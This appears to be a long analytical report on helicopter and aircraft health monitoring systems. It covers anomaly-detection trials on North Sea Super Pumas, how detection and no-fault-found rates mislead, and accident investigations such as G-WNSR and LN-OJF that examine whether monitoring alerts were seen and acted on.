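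A chafed wire can have a similar effect. The maintenance computer may attribute the fault to the unit at the end of the wire, and a mechanic replaces that unit. The message returns on the next cold morning, and a second mechanic replaces the new unit. By the time somebody finds the wire, three sound units may have passed through the workshop. All three removals were needless, but all three alerts were correct that the aircraft had a fault.

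### Why a passed test may be wrong

A workshop can also pass a unit that is faulty. It usually tests the unit on a bench, at room temperature and without vibration, where an intermittent fault, such as a loose connection that opens only in the cold, may not appear. The bench test may also allow wider limits than the aircraft does, or may not exercise the function that failed. Sometimes removing a unit clears the fault for a while, because cutting the power resets its software.

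These errors can greatly affect the rate. For example, mechanics might remove 100 units as faulty, of which 50 are sound, 30 have permanent faults and 20 have intermittent ones. If the workshop finds all of the permanent faults but only 5 of the intermittent ones, it will pass 65 units. The no-fault-found rate is then 65%, although only 50% of the removals were needless. The 15 faulty units that passed return to stock, where they are available for use in another aircraft, and the mechanics who correctly removed them are recorded as having made a mistake.

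A failed workshop test does not prove that the mechanic's diagnosis was right either. The fault may be unrelated to the mechanic's complaint, or somebody may have caused it by dropping the unit, but the removal still counts as justified.

Operators can correct some of these mistakes by tracking each unit by serial number. If a unit comes back from three different aircraft with the same complaint and passes its test each time, it probably has an intermittent fault. If three different units come back from the same aircraft and all pass, the fault is more likely to be in the wiring. A yearly total doesn't distinguish between these cases because it counts each as three results of "no fault found".

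Serial numbers do not show why a unit was removed. If a mechanic writes only the fault code on the tag, the workshop cannot tell whether he checked the diagnosis and has little to help it reproduce the fault. If he also notes that the unit fails after twenty minutes in the cold, the workshop has reason to chill it before the test.

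## Fleet records of faults caught and missed

The benefits of monitoring are harder to count than its drawbacks. A workshop test may show that a part was removed needlessly, but no test can show that removing a part prevented an accident, because the part is no longer flying. The best evidence comes from helicopters, where a single cracked gear can bring down the aircraft. The British regulator has paid for research into helicopter monitoring since the 1980s.

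### The North Sea fleet

Between 1987 and 1991, two operators flew prototype monitoring equipment on helicopters serving the North Sea oil and gas fields. Bristow Helicopters collected 2,091 monitored flight hours on Super Pumas, and British International Helicopters collected 1,887 on Sikorsky S-61Ns. The trials produced no detection rate because, as the CAA's *Helicopter Health Monitoring* (1993) explains, they tested whether the equipment was suitable and reliable in service, not how well it identified defects. The CAA commissioned separate tests on gearboxes with deliberate faults to measure that. In a second CAA paper, also titled *Helicopter Health Monitoring* (1993), British International judged that the technology had the potential to make a worthwhile contribution to safety.

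Operators began fitting HUMS across the North Sea fleet in the early 1990s. The CAA's *Intelligent Management of Helicopter Vibration Health Monitoring Data* (2012) credits HUMS with a significant part in reducing accidents from airworthiness causes. It also quotes the research organisation SINTEF, which in 1999 called HUMS "probably the most significant isolated safety improvement of the last decade".

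These are informed opinions, but the accident rate alone can't confirm them. According to the CAA review of the trials, the rate of fatal airworthiness accidents among large British helicopters had already fallen by about 40% between the mid-1980s and the end of the decade, before the fleet had HUMS. Whatever caused that improvement may have continued. Gearbox failures also still occurred. A later CAA safety review found that the failure of a critical part in the main gearbox was the root cause of three of the last five UK North Sea accidents. There might have been more without monitoring, but the records don't show how many.

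### What a detection percentage counts

When a study gives a percentage, it may be a percentage of samples rather than faults. *Intelligent Management of Helicopter HUMS Data* (Azzam and Harrison, 1999) describes software that checked 133 oil samples from ten Super Puma gearboxes for bearing damage. Eight samples were related to surface flaking on a mast bearing, and nine to similar damage on a second bearing. After training on about half of the samples, the software correctly identified all of the normal samples, all of those from the second bearing and 75% of those from the mast bearing.

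The 75% figure appears to include the four samples from which the software had learned. The software classified two mast bearing samples as normal, and two misses make 75% only if the total is eight. If both misses were among the other four samples, the software recognised only half of those that were new to it.

The software found both faults when results are counted by fault instead of by sample. The most important result for an operator is that the software could have detected the mast bearing fault 170 hours before the chip detector did. One correct sample is enough to start an inspection, so a detector that misses a quarter of samples may still miss very few faults, though data from one bearing can't establish how many it would miss.

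### How advanced anomaly detection works

In 2002, a chip detector warned of metal in the oil of a Super Puma's main gearbox. Mechanics removed the gearbox and found a large crack in the bevel pinion, one of the gears that drive the rotor. A crack of this type does not normally shed metal, and the warning came only because a secondary crack happened to release a fragment. Several condition indicators had been changing, but the HUMS had raised no alert.

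The CAA had already noticed in tests that analysts who looked back through the data could nearly always see a defect before any indicator crossed its threshold. In service, however, analysts had far too much data to examine. The CAA and other sponsors paid GE Aviation to develop software that would pick out the data worth an expert's time, using a method GE Aviation called advanced anomaly detection.

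Faults in critical gears are too rare for software to learn what each one looks like, so the method learns what normal readings look like. It also analyses several indicators together. If two indicators usually rise and fall together, a gearbox with one fairly high and the other fairly low could be within both thresholds, even though no other gearbox in the fleet shows that combination.

The software first removes physically impossible readings and isolated spikes of one or two readings. It keeps longer runs of unusual readings because they may reflect a real change. It then prepares two versions of the data. The absolute version keeps the readings as they are, so that the software can compare a gearbox with the rest of the fleet. The trend version subtracts the running median of the gearbox's own readings, so that a change stands out even if the gearbox is still within the fleet's normal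 range.

For most parts, the main models use eight indicators, so each set of readings is a point in eight-dimensional space. The software models the density of past points as a weighted sum of several bell-shaped distributions. The density at a set of readings x is p(x) = w₁N₁(x) + w₂N₂(x) + … + wₖNₖ(x), where each N is one of the distributions and each w is its weight. One distribution would not be enough, because individual gearboxes differ and maintenance can shift the readings.

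The past data also include readings from bad sensors and perhaps from aircraft with undetected faults. To avoid learning these as normal, the software removes the distributions that represent the fleet poorly. An engineer decides how much to remove by estimating how much of the data is suspect. The usual setting is 1% or 2%, but GE Aviation used 8% for Bristow's Super Pumas because so many of their sensors and cables had caused problems.

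Each new set of readings then receives a fitness score, which falls as the readings become less likely under the model. In the first trial, the software raised an alert when three of the last four scores were below a threshold. For the second, GE Aviation converted the scores to a scale from 0 to 1 and set the threshold at 0.9.

GE Aviation calls this number the "probability of anomaly", but a value of 0.9 does not mean that the gearbox has a 90% chance of being faulty, because a sound gearbox can be very unusual. In one case from the second trial, a shaft's overall vibration was unusually high relative to the strength of its gear vibration, although each indicator was within the normal range for the fleet. The method is designed to find such combinations, but the engineers decided that this one required no action.

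The software also shows how much each indicator contributed to the score, which helps an analyst decide where to start. But GE Aviation's own specialists needed an output that operators do not normally see to identify the two indicators that had triggered the alerts about the shaft. Nobody found out why the relationship between those indicators was abnormal.

When GE Aviation ran the method on the old data from the cracked pinion, the trend score became clearly abnormal about 40 flying hours before mechanics removed the gearbox. No single indicator from this gearbox had stood out convincingly in a comparison of more than 100 gearboxes. Forty hours is roughly eleven days at the rate Bristow's Super Pumas flew during the first trial, assuming a fleet of about 15. The gearbox had not yet failed when it was removed, so the full warning time might have been longer. But this fault had prompted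 the project, and detecting one known fault is weak evidence that the method would detect the next crack.

### Two trials in service

Bristow used the software on its Super Pumas for six months in 2006 and for most of 2008, alongside the existing HUMS alerts:

| | First trial | Second trial |
|---|---|---|
| Flying hours | 9,951 | 11,096 |
| Alerts from the existing HUMS | 1,381 | 1,749 |
| Alerts from anomaly detection | 1,484 | 1,509 |
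| Flying hours per anomaly alert | 6.7 | 7.4 |
| Anomaly alerts with a stricter threshold | Not calculated | 587 |

In 2008, Bristow's existing system also had a new filter that could hide some alerts from staff, so they may have seen fewer than 1,749. Most anomaly alerts in the first trial came from a few aircraft with persistent problems, so there were far more alerts than separate problems. The number of alerts also doesn't give a false-alarm rate, because nobody established the cause of every alert.

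Raising the alert threshold from 0.9 to 0.98 would have cut the alerts by over 60% and still flagged 14 of the 15 cases that GE Aviation selected as examples from the second trial and the preceding year. This result may make the stricter threshold look better than it is, because GE Aviation chose those cases for being informative, and several had strong or long-lasting signs. The stricter threshold is more likely to miss a faint early crack.

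GE Aviation described 30 cases in all, 21 of which it treated as faults in the aircraft or in the monitoring equipment. Sorting the 21 by what was wrong gives a different picture from the overall count:

| Cases treated as faults | Number | Anomaly detection raised an alert | Existing HUMS raised an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft parts | 12 | 11 | 10 |
| Sensors, wiring and data units | 9 | 9 | 4 |
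| Total | 21 | 20 | 14 |

The new method found six more faults than the old system, but only one more damaged aircraft part. Most of its advantage was in finding faulty monitoring equipment, which is useful because a bad sensor can hide a crack or send mechanics to the wrong part. In one aircraft, a short circuit in a sensor cable led to needless work on the tail rotor.

The table also doesn't show when alerts began. On one accessory gearbox, the new method began raising alerts in October 2007, a year before the existing system did. Mechanics removed the gearbox in December 2008, together with the main gearbox, because of metal in the oil. The early alerts gave more than a year's notice if they reflected the damage that shed the metal, but they were false alarms if they reflected a harmless peculiarity unrelated to the later fault.

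An examination of the dismantled gearbox could have helped to settle the question. Bristow asked the manufacturer for a report on this and other rejected gearboxes, but received none during either trial. GE Aviation therefore relied on whether the operator had decided maintenance was needed and whether the readings returned to normal afterwards. A return to normal is weak evidence of a fault, because healthy gearboxes differ, and replacing an unusual but healthy one with a more typical one would have the same effect.

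Readings sometimes returned to normal without repair. On one gearbox, the vibration of a large gear was abnormally weak from the start of monitoring, then rose over about a month until it matched the rest of the fleet. Nobody found out why. If Bristow had replaced the gearbox halfway through that month, the case might well have been listed as a fault caught.

The regulator and its partners paid for the work, and Bristow's engineers judged many of the alerts. But GE Aviation developed the method, selected the examples and wrote the report, and a helicopter manufacturer had already licensed the system when the CAA published the report. The alert counts are therefore more reliable than the conclusion that the new method was better than the old one at finding aircraft faults.

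### A fault that the whole fleet shares

The new method missed one aircraft fault, bearing damage in a tail rotor. The existing HUMS had raised alerts, and inspectors found three damaged bearings. Other aircraft had the same damage after a change of grease. GE Aviation suggested that the model may have been trained on data that already contained the problem.

Software that compares each aircraft with the rest of its fleet is poor at detecting faults that much of the fleet shares. If a bad batch of grease or a design flaw affects many aircraft, the software may treat the resulting vibration as normal. A fixed threshold or a mechanic who remembers how the bearings used to look would not have this weakness.

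GE Aviation offered a second explanation, that a model with eight indicators was not sensitive enough to a change in only one. It built a smaller model from shaft indicators alone, which raised clear alerts on the same data. Adding models in response to each miss should improve the system, but their success on past misses is weak evidence that the system will catch faults nobody has yet seen.

### Tail rotors and the last flight

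Drive-system monitoring addresses only some of the failures that cause helicopter accidents. The CAA's *The Application of Advanced Anomaly Detection to Tail Rotor HUMS Data* (2012) notes that rotor failures cause about as many accidents as drive-system failures. GE Aviation identified five rotor failures for which HUMS data existed. In the two main rotor cases, the data contained no sign of the fault. In the three tail rotor cases, analysts found signs afterwards. The HUMS had raised an alert in one of these, but maintenance staff misdiagnosed the fault and did the wrong work.

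The existing system gave no alert in four of the five cases. In the remaining case it gave an alert, but people failed to find the fault. The five cases include only faults that became failures, so they exclude any rotor fault that mechanics found and repaired after an alert. Calling this a detection rate of 20% would therefore be unfair.

Anomaly detection identified the affected aircraft in all three tail rotor cases, but in two of them the warning would have come very late. One helicopter could have triggered an alert on the flight before it stopped to refuel for its final flight. Another could have triggered one after its first flight of the day, and the failure occurred on its second. The CAA concluded that warnings were unlikely to come much before the end of the flight preceding the failure.

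Bristow's trial system copied its data from Aberdeen to GE Aviation's server each night, so a warning about either tail rotor would probably have arrived too late. The regulator recommended that operators download and review the data between flights where possible, and asked designers to consider showing alerts in the cockpit after landing. The S-61N prototype in the earlier trials had already analysed vibration during flight, and ground crew could read the result from a portable unit at the aircraft, according to the CAA paper on that trial.

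But speed would leave people less time for judgement. Tail rotor readings are particularly vulnerable to bad sensors and wiring, which can cause many false alarms. GE Aviation also found no consistent link in Bristow's records between the pattern of vibration and the type of tail rotor fault. A crew could therefore face a doubtful alert between two flights with little indication of which part to examine. Inspecting might still be right because the loss would be so large, but a quick inspection could miss the fault, as it did with the misdiagnosed alert.

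### Claims for airline and military fleets

Airlines and software vendors tend to report cancellations or unscheduled removals, such as the 25% cut in unscheduled maintenance that Miller and colleagues took from a trade website. These figures matter to passengers and accountants, but they do not show how many faults monitoring caught or missed.

Even if the figure is accurate, an airline could achieve it in several ways. An airline might make 400 unscheduled and 600 scheduled removals of a certain pump in one year, then 300 unscheduled and 850 scheduled removals in the year after it installs the software. Unscheduled removals would have fallen by 25%, but the airline would be removing 15% more pumps overall. It may be happy with that, because a planned overnight removal costs less than a cancelled flight, but some of the extra pumps may have had years of life left.

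Other factors also affect cancellations. An airline that buys predictive software may also be buying newer aircraft, keeping more spare parts or leaving more time between flights. The airline could isolate the software's effect by introducing it first on randomly chosen aircraft and comparing them with the rest over the same months.

The US armed forces have no standard way to identify parts removed because of a forecast, which makes even a simple comparison difficult. The strongest independent figures in this area are for diagnosing existing failures, not predicting them. In the 2014 tests of the F-35, the diagnostics could detect 81% of mission-critical failures, and they correctly detected 81% of the failures they could detect. If both figures applied to the same set of failures, the diagnostics would have caught about 66% of them.

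### Counting the misses

Replacing a part destroys some of the evidence about whether the alert was right. Suppose the software predicts that a pump will fail within 50 hours, and a mechanic replaces it after 20. Nobody will learn whether it would have lasted another 30 hours or another 3,000. Running the old pump on a test rig could show this, though the rig would have to reproduce the loads and temperatures of flight.

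Inspecting the parts without alerts matters just as much, because it reveals faults the software missed. In another invented example, the software flags 10 of 100 gearboxes, and mechanics dismantle those 10 and find faults in 8. If nobody examines the other 90, the software seems to have caught every fault. If workshops later dismantle the 90 at their scheduled overhaul and find 4 more faults that were there all along, the software caught 8 of 12, or 67%.

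Workshops already dismantle gearboxes for overhaul, so operators could obtain this information without opening extra ones. The CAA recommended that manufacturers and overhaul agencies reliably record the condition in which they find parts. Measuring misses would also require records of gearboxes with no alerts, and whoever describes the parts should not know which gearboxes the software had flagged. The calculation should also include faults the software was never designed to detect, listed separately so that a good result on gears does not conceal a poor one on rotors.

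A fair comparison with scheduled inspection would also need the date each method first showed a sign of the fault. Otherwise the method that acts first gets all the credit, because once mechanics have removed a gearbox on a vibration alert, the chip detector cannot find the same fault. The CAA review of the early trials describes vibration monitoring as suited to fatigue cracks and oil debris monitoring as suited to surface wear. The most useful measure may therefore be how many faults would go undetected if an operator stopped using one method.

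Mechanics' and analysts' judgement is the hardest to compare, because few records show what a person suspected before seeing the alert. Azzam and Harrison describe a small exception. Their software flagged one Super Puma for a probable main rotor fault and raised a query about another. A line engineer was also concerned about a third, which the software had not singled out because its data were incomplete. They give no inspection result to show whether his concern was justified, but he evidently knew something that the software's data did not include.

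The observation that analysts can nearly always see a defect before the threshold is crossed also needs a proper test. Those analysts were reviewing tests in which they knew a fault existed, and rising lines are common in data from sound gearboxes too. Researchers could give analysts and the software the same mixture of records from sound and damaged gearboxes, ending at different times before removal, and have each select gearboxes for inspection. They could then compare how many faults each missed and how many sound gearboxes each selected.

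## Helicopter investigations: when monitoring data did not prevent a failure

Fleet records seldom show what people thought when they saw an alert. Accident investigators can often find out, because they interview the engineers, listen to the cockpit recording and compare both with the monitoring data. *Report on the accident to Sikorsky S-92A, G-WNSR* (2018), by Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB), gives an unusually full account. G-WNSR was a helicopter that CHC Scotia flew from Aberdeen to oil and gas platforms in the North Sea.

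In December 2016, a bearing in the tail rotor controls of an S-92 helicopter overheated and broke up. The tail rotor stops a helicopter from spinning in the opposite direction to its main rotor, and the pilot steers with pedals that change the angle of the tail rotor's blades. On the S-92, a hydraulic servo changes the angle by pushing and pulling a shaft. The shaft turns with the tail rotor but the servo does not, so a bearing connects them. If the bearing fails, the pilot can lose control of which way the helicopter points.

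### The evening before

On 27 December, the helicopter's rotors turned for 10.4 hours, and the HUMS recorded the first exceedance from the tail gearbox, where the bearing sits, after 6.9 hours. The helicopter then landed on two platforms without shutting down, and more exceedances followed in the last hour of the flight back to Aberdeen. The condition indicator measured the gearbox's vibration relative to its own normal level, which was set at 1. The alert threshold was 1.75, and the last reading of the day was just over 17.

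The pilots did not know about this because the only alert the HUMS could display in flight was for a nearly full memory card. The first chance to see the exceedances came that evening, when a licensed engineer downloaded the data. He liked to review it before other work in case it changed what he had to do. The main program showed every component as healthy. He then opened a separate program for the tail gearbox, which drew a graph on which the user had to spot any exceedance. CHC's written procedure did not include this step, but its engineers routinely carried it out.

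The graph looked odd to the engineer because the red threshold line, usually near the top, was near the bottom. The program stretched the vertical axis to fit the highest reading, so a low red line meant that some reading was far above it. The engineer had never seen an exceedance, but he remembered from his training that the axes rescaled. He could not find the high reading, though. The horizontal axis covered 82 days and the two largest readings came from the last hour, so they were almost invisible against the right-hand edge.

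Two engineers suspected an exceedance and tried to zoom in on the graph. In the main program, dragging the mouse to the right, either upwards or downwards, enlarged part of a graph. In the tail gearbox program, only dragging down and to the right did so, and every other direction zoomed out. The user guide gave the method that worked in both programs, but neither the guide nor the training mentioned the difference. After several attempts the graph had not changed, and the engineers began to think that its strange scale was a software glitch.

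After the colleague went back to his own work, the first engineer was still uneasy and made a mental note to tell his supervisor before he signed the release to service. He spent the rest of the evening doing maintenance and personally checking the safety-critical work. At about 23:45 he returned to the paperwork and released the helicopter, having forgotten about the graph. Earlier in the shift he had gone home for an hour to meet the police after an attempted break-in at his garage, and the AAIB thinks this may have contributed to his forgetting. He remembered the graph the next afternoon, on his way to work after managers had called him about a serious tail rotor problem.

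As a second check, CHC's system sent the data overnight to a support team in Norway, which found the exceedances the next morning. The team telephoned Aberdeen at 13:11, more than four hours after the accident.

### A swing to the right

On the morning of 28 December, the HUMS took 12 sets of readings from the tail gearbox during the flight to the Elgin platform, and the last nine exceeded limits. When the helicopter lifted off again with nine passengers, its nose swung 45° to the right, even though the commander had fully pressed the left pedal. He landed at once. On a second attempt the controls responded normally, and the crew set off for the West Franklin platform, five minutes away.

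The pilots blamed the wind. This was a reasonable first guess, because the commander expected the S-92 to be awkward in a wind from the left, and the co-pilot knew that the structures around the Elgin deck could cause turbulence. But the cockpit recording suggests that neither was satisfied with this explanation. The commander called the swing "very very strange" and said on the way that he had thought something was wrong with the tail rotor. The co-pilot noticed that the explanation did not fit, remarking that with the wind on their left, the nose should have gone left, but by then it was time to prepare for the landing.

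The pilots lost all control of the tail rotor about four feet above the West Franklin deck. The helicopter spun 187° to the right, struck the deck and stopped near the edge. Nobody was hurt. The AAIB concluded that if this had happened earlier in the flight, the helicopter would most likely have come down out of control in the sea.

The investigators attribute the decision to continue to plan continuation bias, an unconscious tendency to keep to the original plan when circumstances have changed. The second lift-off must have made it easier to continue, like a built-in test that passes because an intermittent fault is absent at the time.

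The pilots also lacked information that might have changed their minds. After the accident, Sikorsky searched its archive of flight data and found that S-92 pilots hardly ever use full pedal but had done so in each earlier failure of this bearing. Nobody had made that search before, so no manual listed full pedal as a reason to stop.

### Whose judgement failed

Automation bias is a poor description of what the engineer did. If monitoring had displaced his judgement, he would have stopped when the main program showed every component as healthy. Instead, he noticed a small oddity on a second screen, suspected the right explanation and asked for another opinion. He came closest to misplaced trust when the zoom function failed and he and his colleague took this to mean that there was no peak to find. In fact, they were using the function wrongly. Even then, he did not fully accept the conclusion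 that there was no peak.

The cry-wolf effect is not a much better explanation. This indicator had produced many false alerts across the S-92 fleet, and to eliminate them Sikorsky raised the threshold from 1.75 to 2.5 in 2015 for users of its newer software. But this engineer had never seen an exceedance, so he had no experience of false ones that might have made him dismissive. A reading of 17 would also have exceeded either threshold.

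Like the second student in Skitka's experiment, the second engineer added little, because he had the same trouble with the same graph. The support team in Norway would have been a more independent check. Its specialists were available at any hour, but the procedure was to call them about an alert, and the two engineers had not established that there was one.

An aircraft can be released to service only if there is no known danger to the flight. The engineer knew about an odd graph, but because of how the data was displayed, he did not learn that a bearing was failing. Sikorsky had already been offering new software since May 2015 that listed every exceedance on its opening page. CHC was trying it out, but Sikorsky did not publish the accompanying changes to the maintenance manual until March 2017. With that software, the engineer would probably have seen the exceedance as soon as he loaded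 the data, instead of having to remember a vague worry for several hours.

The pilots misjudged the situation unaided, with no HUMS display that could have warned or falsely reassured them. In *Sikorsky S-92A, G-WNSR*, the AAIB says it thinks they would probably have consulted one after the first swing. It recommended giving crews this information before take-off and after landing, but according to the report, EASA has declined to require this.

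### Four hours of warning

In a preliminary bulletin, the AAIB (2017) gave the time from the first exceedance to the failure as 4.5 hours. The final report puts it at about four flying hours, or five hours with the rotors turning. Either way, the warning was much shorter than the 25 flying hours that CAP 753, the CAA's guidance on helicopter vibration monitoring, allows between reviews of the data. The limit falls to 10 hours for an indicator that needs close monitoring, but this one did not have that status. Under CHC's own stricter rules, engineers reviewed the data whenever a helicopter returned to a main base, and at least every five flying hours.

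Suppose engineers always wait the full interval between reviews and a fault is equally likely to appear at any point within it. The chance that a review falls between the first exceedance and the failure is then the warning time divided by the interval, up to a maximum of 100%.

| Flying hours between reviews | Chance of a review in time with 4 hours' warning | Chance with 16 hours' warning |
|---|---|---|
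| 25 | 16% | 64% |
| 10 | 40% | 100% |
| 5 | 80% | 100% |

The last column is included because Sikorsky later reanalysed G-WNSR's data using other indicators and new algorithms, and extended the warning to just over 16 flying hours. Changing the original indicator's threshold would not have given an earlier warning, because the readings rose suddenly rather than gradually. The 16-hour figure calls for some caution, since Sikorsky developed the method knowing which bearing had failed.

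The table also assumes that a review in time leads to a repair. On G-WNSR, the engineer reviewed the data in time, with about an hour and a half of running left before the failure.

More frequent sampling might also help. The S-92's equipment recorded data from the tail gearbox for at least ten seconds, took about a minute and a half to process it, and then moved on to other sensors. A full cycle lasted about eight minutes, so each sensor contributed data for only about 2% of the time in cruise. The system recorded no tail gearbox data during the swing at Elgin because it did so only in steady cruising flight.

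Timing also mattered in two earlier accidents. In 2012, two EC225 Super Pumas, G-REDW and G-CHCN, ditched in the sea after a vertical shaft in the main gearbox failed. Investigators found one HUMS indicator that could have revealed the failure 4.62 flying hours ahead on the first helicopter and 4.75 on the second. The review interval was 10 flying hours, so on the assumptions in the table, a review would catch slightly fewer than half of such faults in time. After the accidents, the operators had to download the data at least every four flying hours until the manufacturer added a cockpit warning for that indicator.

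The short warning is enough to explain how both shafts could fail without anyone misjudging an alert. Somebody may still have seen an early rise in the readings and thought it unimportant, but the short warning gives no reason to think so. The two ditchings are therefore weak evidence about judgement and much better evidence that a fault can develop faster than a review schedule allows for.

### A bearing without a sensor

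In June 2022, a Leonardo AW139 registered G-CIMU flew from Norwich to the North Sea, landed on seven rigs and returned. Its tail rotor controls contain a bearing that does much the same job as the one on the S-92. On the daily walk-round, mechanics noticed a hole worn in the cover over this bearing. Under it they found a large amount of carbon dust and a bearing so badly damaged that it fell to pieces when they removed it. The AAIB (2026) concluded that the pilots would probably have lost control of the tail rotor if the helicopter had kept flying.

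The HUMS had given no relevant alert. It had 17 vibration sensors and could monitor 60 components, but this bearing was not one of them. The operator reviewed the data as usual and saw nothing of concern. Leonardo examined the data again after the discovery and found steady trends for the tail rotor and its gearbox over the previous 200 flying hours. One indicator was slightly above the fleet average, which Leonardo attributed to earlier maintenance. The lack of alerts did not mean that the whole tail rotor was sound, and there is no sign that the mechanics assumed it did. They carried out the walk-round and found the hole.

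On a leg between two rigs, one of the pilots had also remarked in passing that the pedals seemed "a bit strange", with one further forward than the other. The crew reported no control problem after landing.

The comment helped prompt a further search of the data. A worn bearing alters the relationship between the pedals and the tail rotor blades, so the pilot has to hold the pedals in a different position to fly straight. The HUMS recorded pedal position, but nobody used it to check the bearing. Investigators searched the records of nearly 900 flights for those with more than 100 seconds at 145 to 150 knots, and calculated the average pedal position for each. The average was fairly stable until about 7 June, roughly 15 flying hours before the discovery, and then began to drift. Four AW139s with sound bearings showed no such drift.

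The pilot had apparently felt a change that was already in the data. Neither his remark nor the drift would have been convincing alone, but an engineer who knew about both might well have looked at the tail rotor. The AAIB recommended that Leonardo explore monitoring of pedal trends. Such a check would need testing on many more than four helicopters without faults, because routine adjustments to the controls may also move the average.

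The walk-round caught, just in time, a fault that the monitoring could not. The AAIB thinks the bearing probably lost its remaining resistance in the final moments of the last flight. If that had happened a few minutes earlier, during a hover over a rig, the mechanics might never have had the chance to find the hole.

Leonardo already had reason to worry about this kind of bearing. In 2018, an almost identical one seized on a Leonardo AW169 helicopter, G-VSKP, as it climbed out of a football stadium in Leicester, and all five people on board died. Leonardo then moved a vibration sensor on the AW169 and the larger AW189 to monitor the bearing. It told investigators that it could not make the same change on the AW139 because the control mechanism was different. It also did not fit the AW139 with the new all-steel bearing it had developed for the other two types, although the AAIB says this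 would have been possible. G-CIMU gave no alert because of a limit in its monitoring equipment, which people had decided to accept.

### Cracks that shed little metal

In two other accidents, the main rotor came off a Super Puma in flight. G-REDL, an AS332 L2, crashed off Scotland in 2009. LN-OJF, an EC225, crashed near Bergen in April 2016, killing all 13 people on board. According to Accident Investigation Board Norway's *Report on the air accident near Turøy* (2018), both accidents resulted from a fatigue fracture in one of the eight second-stage planet gears, which help to drive the main rotor.

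The designers had expected chip detectors to reveal a crack in such a gear, because damage of this type usually begins with spalling, in which flakes of metal break off the surface. This safeguard did not work on G-REDL, which the Norwegian investigators attributed to a ring of magnets in the gearbox and to human factors. The magnets presumably held particles that would otherwise have reached a detector, since Airbus Helicopters and EASA later relied mainly on removing the magnets to make the fleet safe.

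"Human factors" is too broad a term to classify the case. It could mean that staff didn't look for particles, that they found some but misjudged where they came from, or that they recognised a warning and discounted it. Any of these would be a failure by people as well as by the equipment, but only some would involve an alert that somebody saw. The term doesn't support the idea that staff gave up their own judgement in favour of a machine's.

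LN-OJF had no such magnets. The crack began at a microscopic pit in the surface that the gear's bearing rollers ran on. It spread below the surface, released only a few particles, and then turned towards the gear teeth. The crew received no warning before the rotor separated. The investigators found no evidence that the operator's maintenance had contributed. They judged that neither the maintenance procedures nor the onboard monitoring equipment was likely to detect this kind of failure.

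After the G-REDL accident, Airbus Helicopters ran a gearbox on a test rig to study how spalling develops, and found that the chip detection system had an overall efficiency of 12%. The company considered this sufficient to detect ordinary spalling in time, but the Norwegian investigators considered it inadequate for a part whose failure destroys the helicopter.

The disagreement is about how much metal a crack sheds. Suppose that a detector has a 12% chance of catching each particle and that one detected particle triggers an alert. If a crack sheds 100 particles, detection is almost certain. If it sheds 10, the chance is about 72%, and if it sheds 5, about 47%. These particle counts are invented, and a real detector may need more than one particle, but they show how a system could work well for ordinary spalling and still miss the crack on LN-OJF. The rig may also have made detection look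 too reliable, because it had no standard oil cooler. On LN-OJF, investigators found that the cooler trapped the largest particles before they reached the oil filter.

Airbus Helicopters did not analyse the test results until 2016, and the test had led to no safety changes by the time LN-OJF crashed. Yet the British investigators of the G-REDL accident had already suggested that a crack might grow below the surface and shed no metal until late. In reply to one of their recommendations, Airbus Helicopters said that magnetic plugs and chip detectors "are sufficient to ensure flight safety".

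This is the clearest example in these accidents of people assuming that all was well because a system gave no warning. The manufacturer's engineers and the regulator made this assumption, and unlike mechanics at the end of a shift, they had years to consider the problem. In their defence, nobody seems to have known of a planet gear that had failed without first shedding metal, and the crack that the British investigators had imagined started differently from the one on LN-OJF. Accident Investigation Board Norway accepted both points but still concluded that uncertainty about the cause was no reason to delay precautions.

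### What kind of failure each case was

The cases differ in whether there was an alert at all and, if there was, whether anyone could have seen it in time:

| Case | What the monitoring showed | What people did with it | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| G-REDL, 2009 | A ring of magnets hindered the detection of metal particles | Human factors contributed | Fault hard to detect, with an unclear human error |
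| EC225 ditchings, 2012 | An indicator could have revealed the fault less than five flying hours before | The 10-hour interval allowed the review to come too late | Alert probably not seen |
| LN-OJF, 2016 | No warning to the crew | There was no warning to act on | Fault not detectable with the equipment fitted |
| G-WNSR, 2016 | Exceedances up to about ten times the threshold | An engineer saw an odd graph, suspected a glitch and forgot to report it | Alert hidden by a poor display, then partly discounted |
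| G-CIMU, 2022 | No vibration alert, but an unnoticed drift in pedal position | Mechanics found the damage on a walk-round | Part not monitored |

There is no good evidence in any of these cases that a pilot or mechanic accepted a monitoring system's result over their own evidence. In the LN-OJF and G-CIMU cases, the sensors limited what the monitoring could detect, and the interval between data reviews best explains the ditchings. In the G-WNSR case, a poor display combined with an ordinary lapse of memory, and the engineer's judgement was better than the tool he was using. The G-REDL case remains open.

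Investigators may also find it harder to establish that a mechanic had stopped using his own judgement than that a sensor was missing. Suppose a mechanic used to run his hand along a drive shaft to feel for roughness, but stopped when the HUMS arrived because he expected it to find any problem. If the shaft later fails, his records will look the same as those of a mechanic who checked it and felt nothing. Investigators can confirm from a drawing that a bearing had no sensor, but they need a witness who noticed the change in the mechanic's habits and will admit to it.

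### What accident reports leave out

Accident reports are also subject to selection bias, because an accident happens only if every safeguard has failed. The reports will therefore always make the safeguards look bad. If monitoring catches 95 of 100 developing faults and the other 5 cause accidents, investigators will find that monitoring failed in 5 cases out of 5. If it catches only 10, there will be many more accidents, but investigators will again find that it failed every time.

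The same bias distorts the comparison between causes. Suppose that 50 faults develop in parts without sensors. Inspectors find 40 of them, and the other 10 cause accidents. Another 50 faults raise alerts. Engineers wrongly dismiss 20 of these alerts, but a second reviewer catches 18 of the mistakes, so only 2 faults cause accidents. Judging from the accident reports, missing sensors would appear to be five times as big a problem as dismissed alerts. The reports would not include the 18 wrong dismissals that the second reviewer caught.

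CHC's team in Norway came close to being such a reviewer. If G-WNSR had been due to leave Aberdeen that afternoon, the telephone call would probably have kept it on the ground, and the engineer's mistake would not have led to an accident report.

An account of an accident can also easily overlook needless maintenance, some of which the accident itself may cause. After the G-WNSR accident, operators inspected this bearing across the S-92 fleet. By April 2017, they had reported on 253 helicopters and sent 19 shafts with their bearings back to Sikorsky. They removed 10 because the HUMS indicator had crossed 1.75, 4 because the bearing felt rough and 5 because of how it looked. Only one of the 19 bearings had unusual wear, so at least 9 of the 10 that the indicator had flagged did not, although the same indicator had correctly identified the failing bearing on G-WNSR. The removals may still have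 been worthwhile, given the harm a failure could have done.

Serious failures do not always lead to an investigation. CHC reported the G-WNSR accident to the CAA on the day it happened, but the AAIB learned of it from the media eight days later. In 2012, an AW139 based in Qatar lost tail rotor control in flight after the same type of bearing failed as on G-CIMU. The pilot landed safely, and no independent body investigated.

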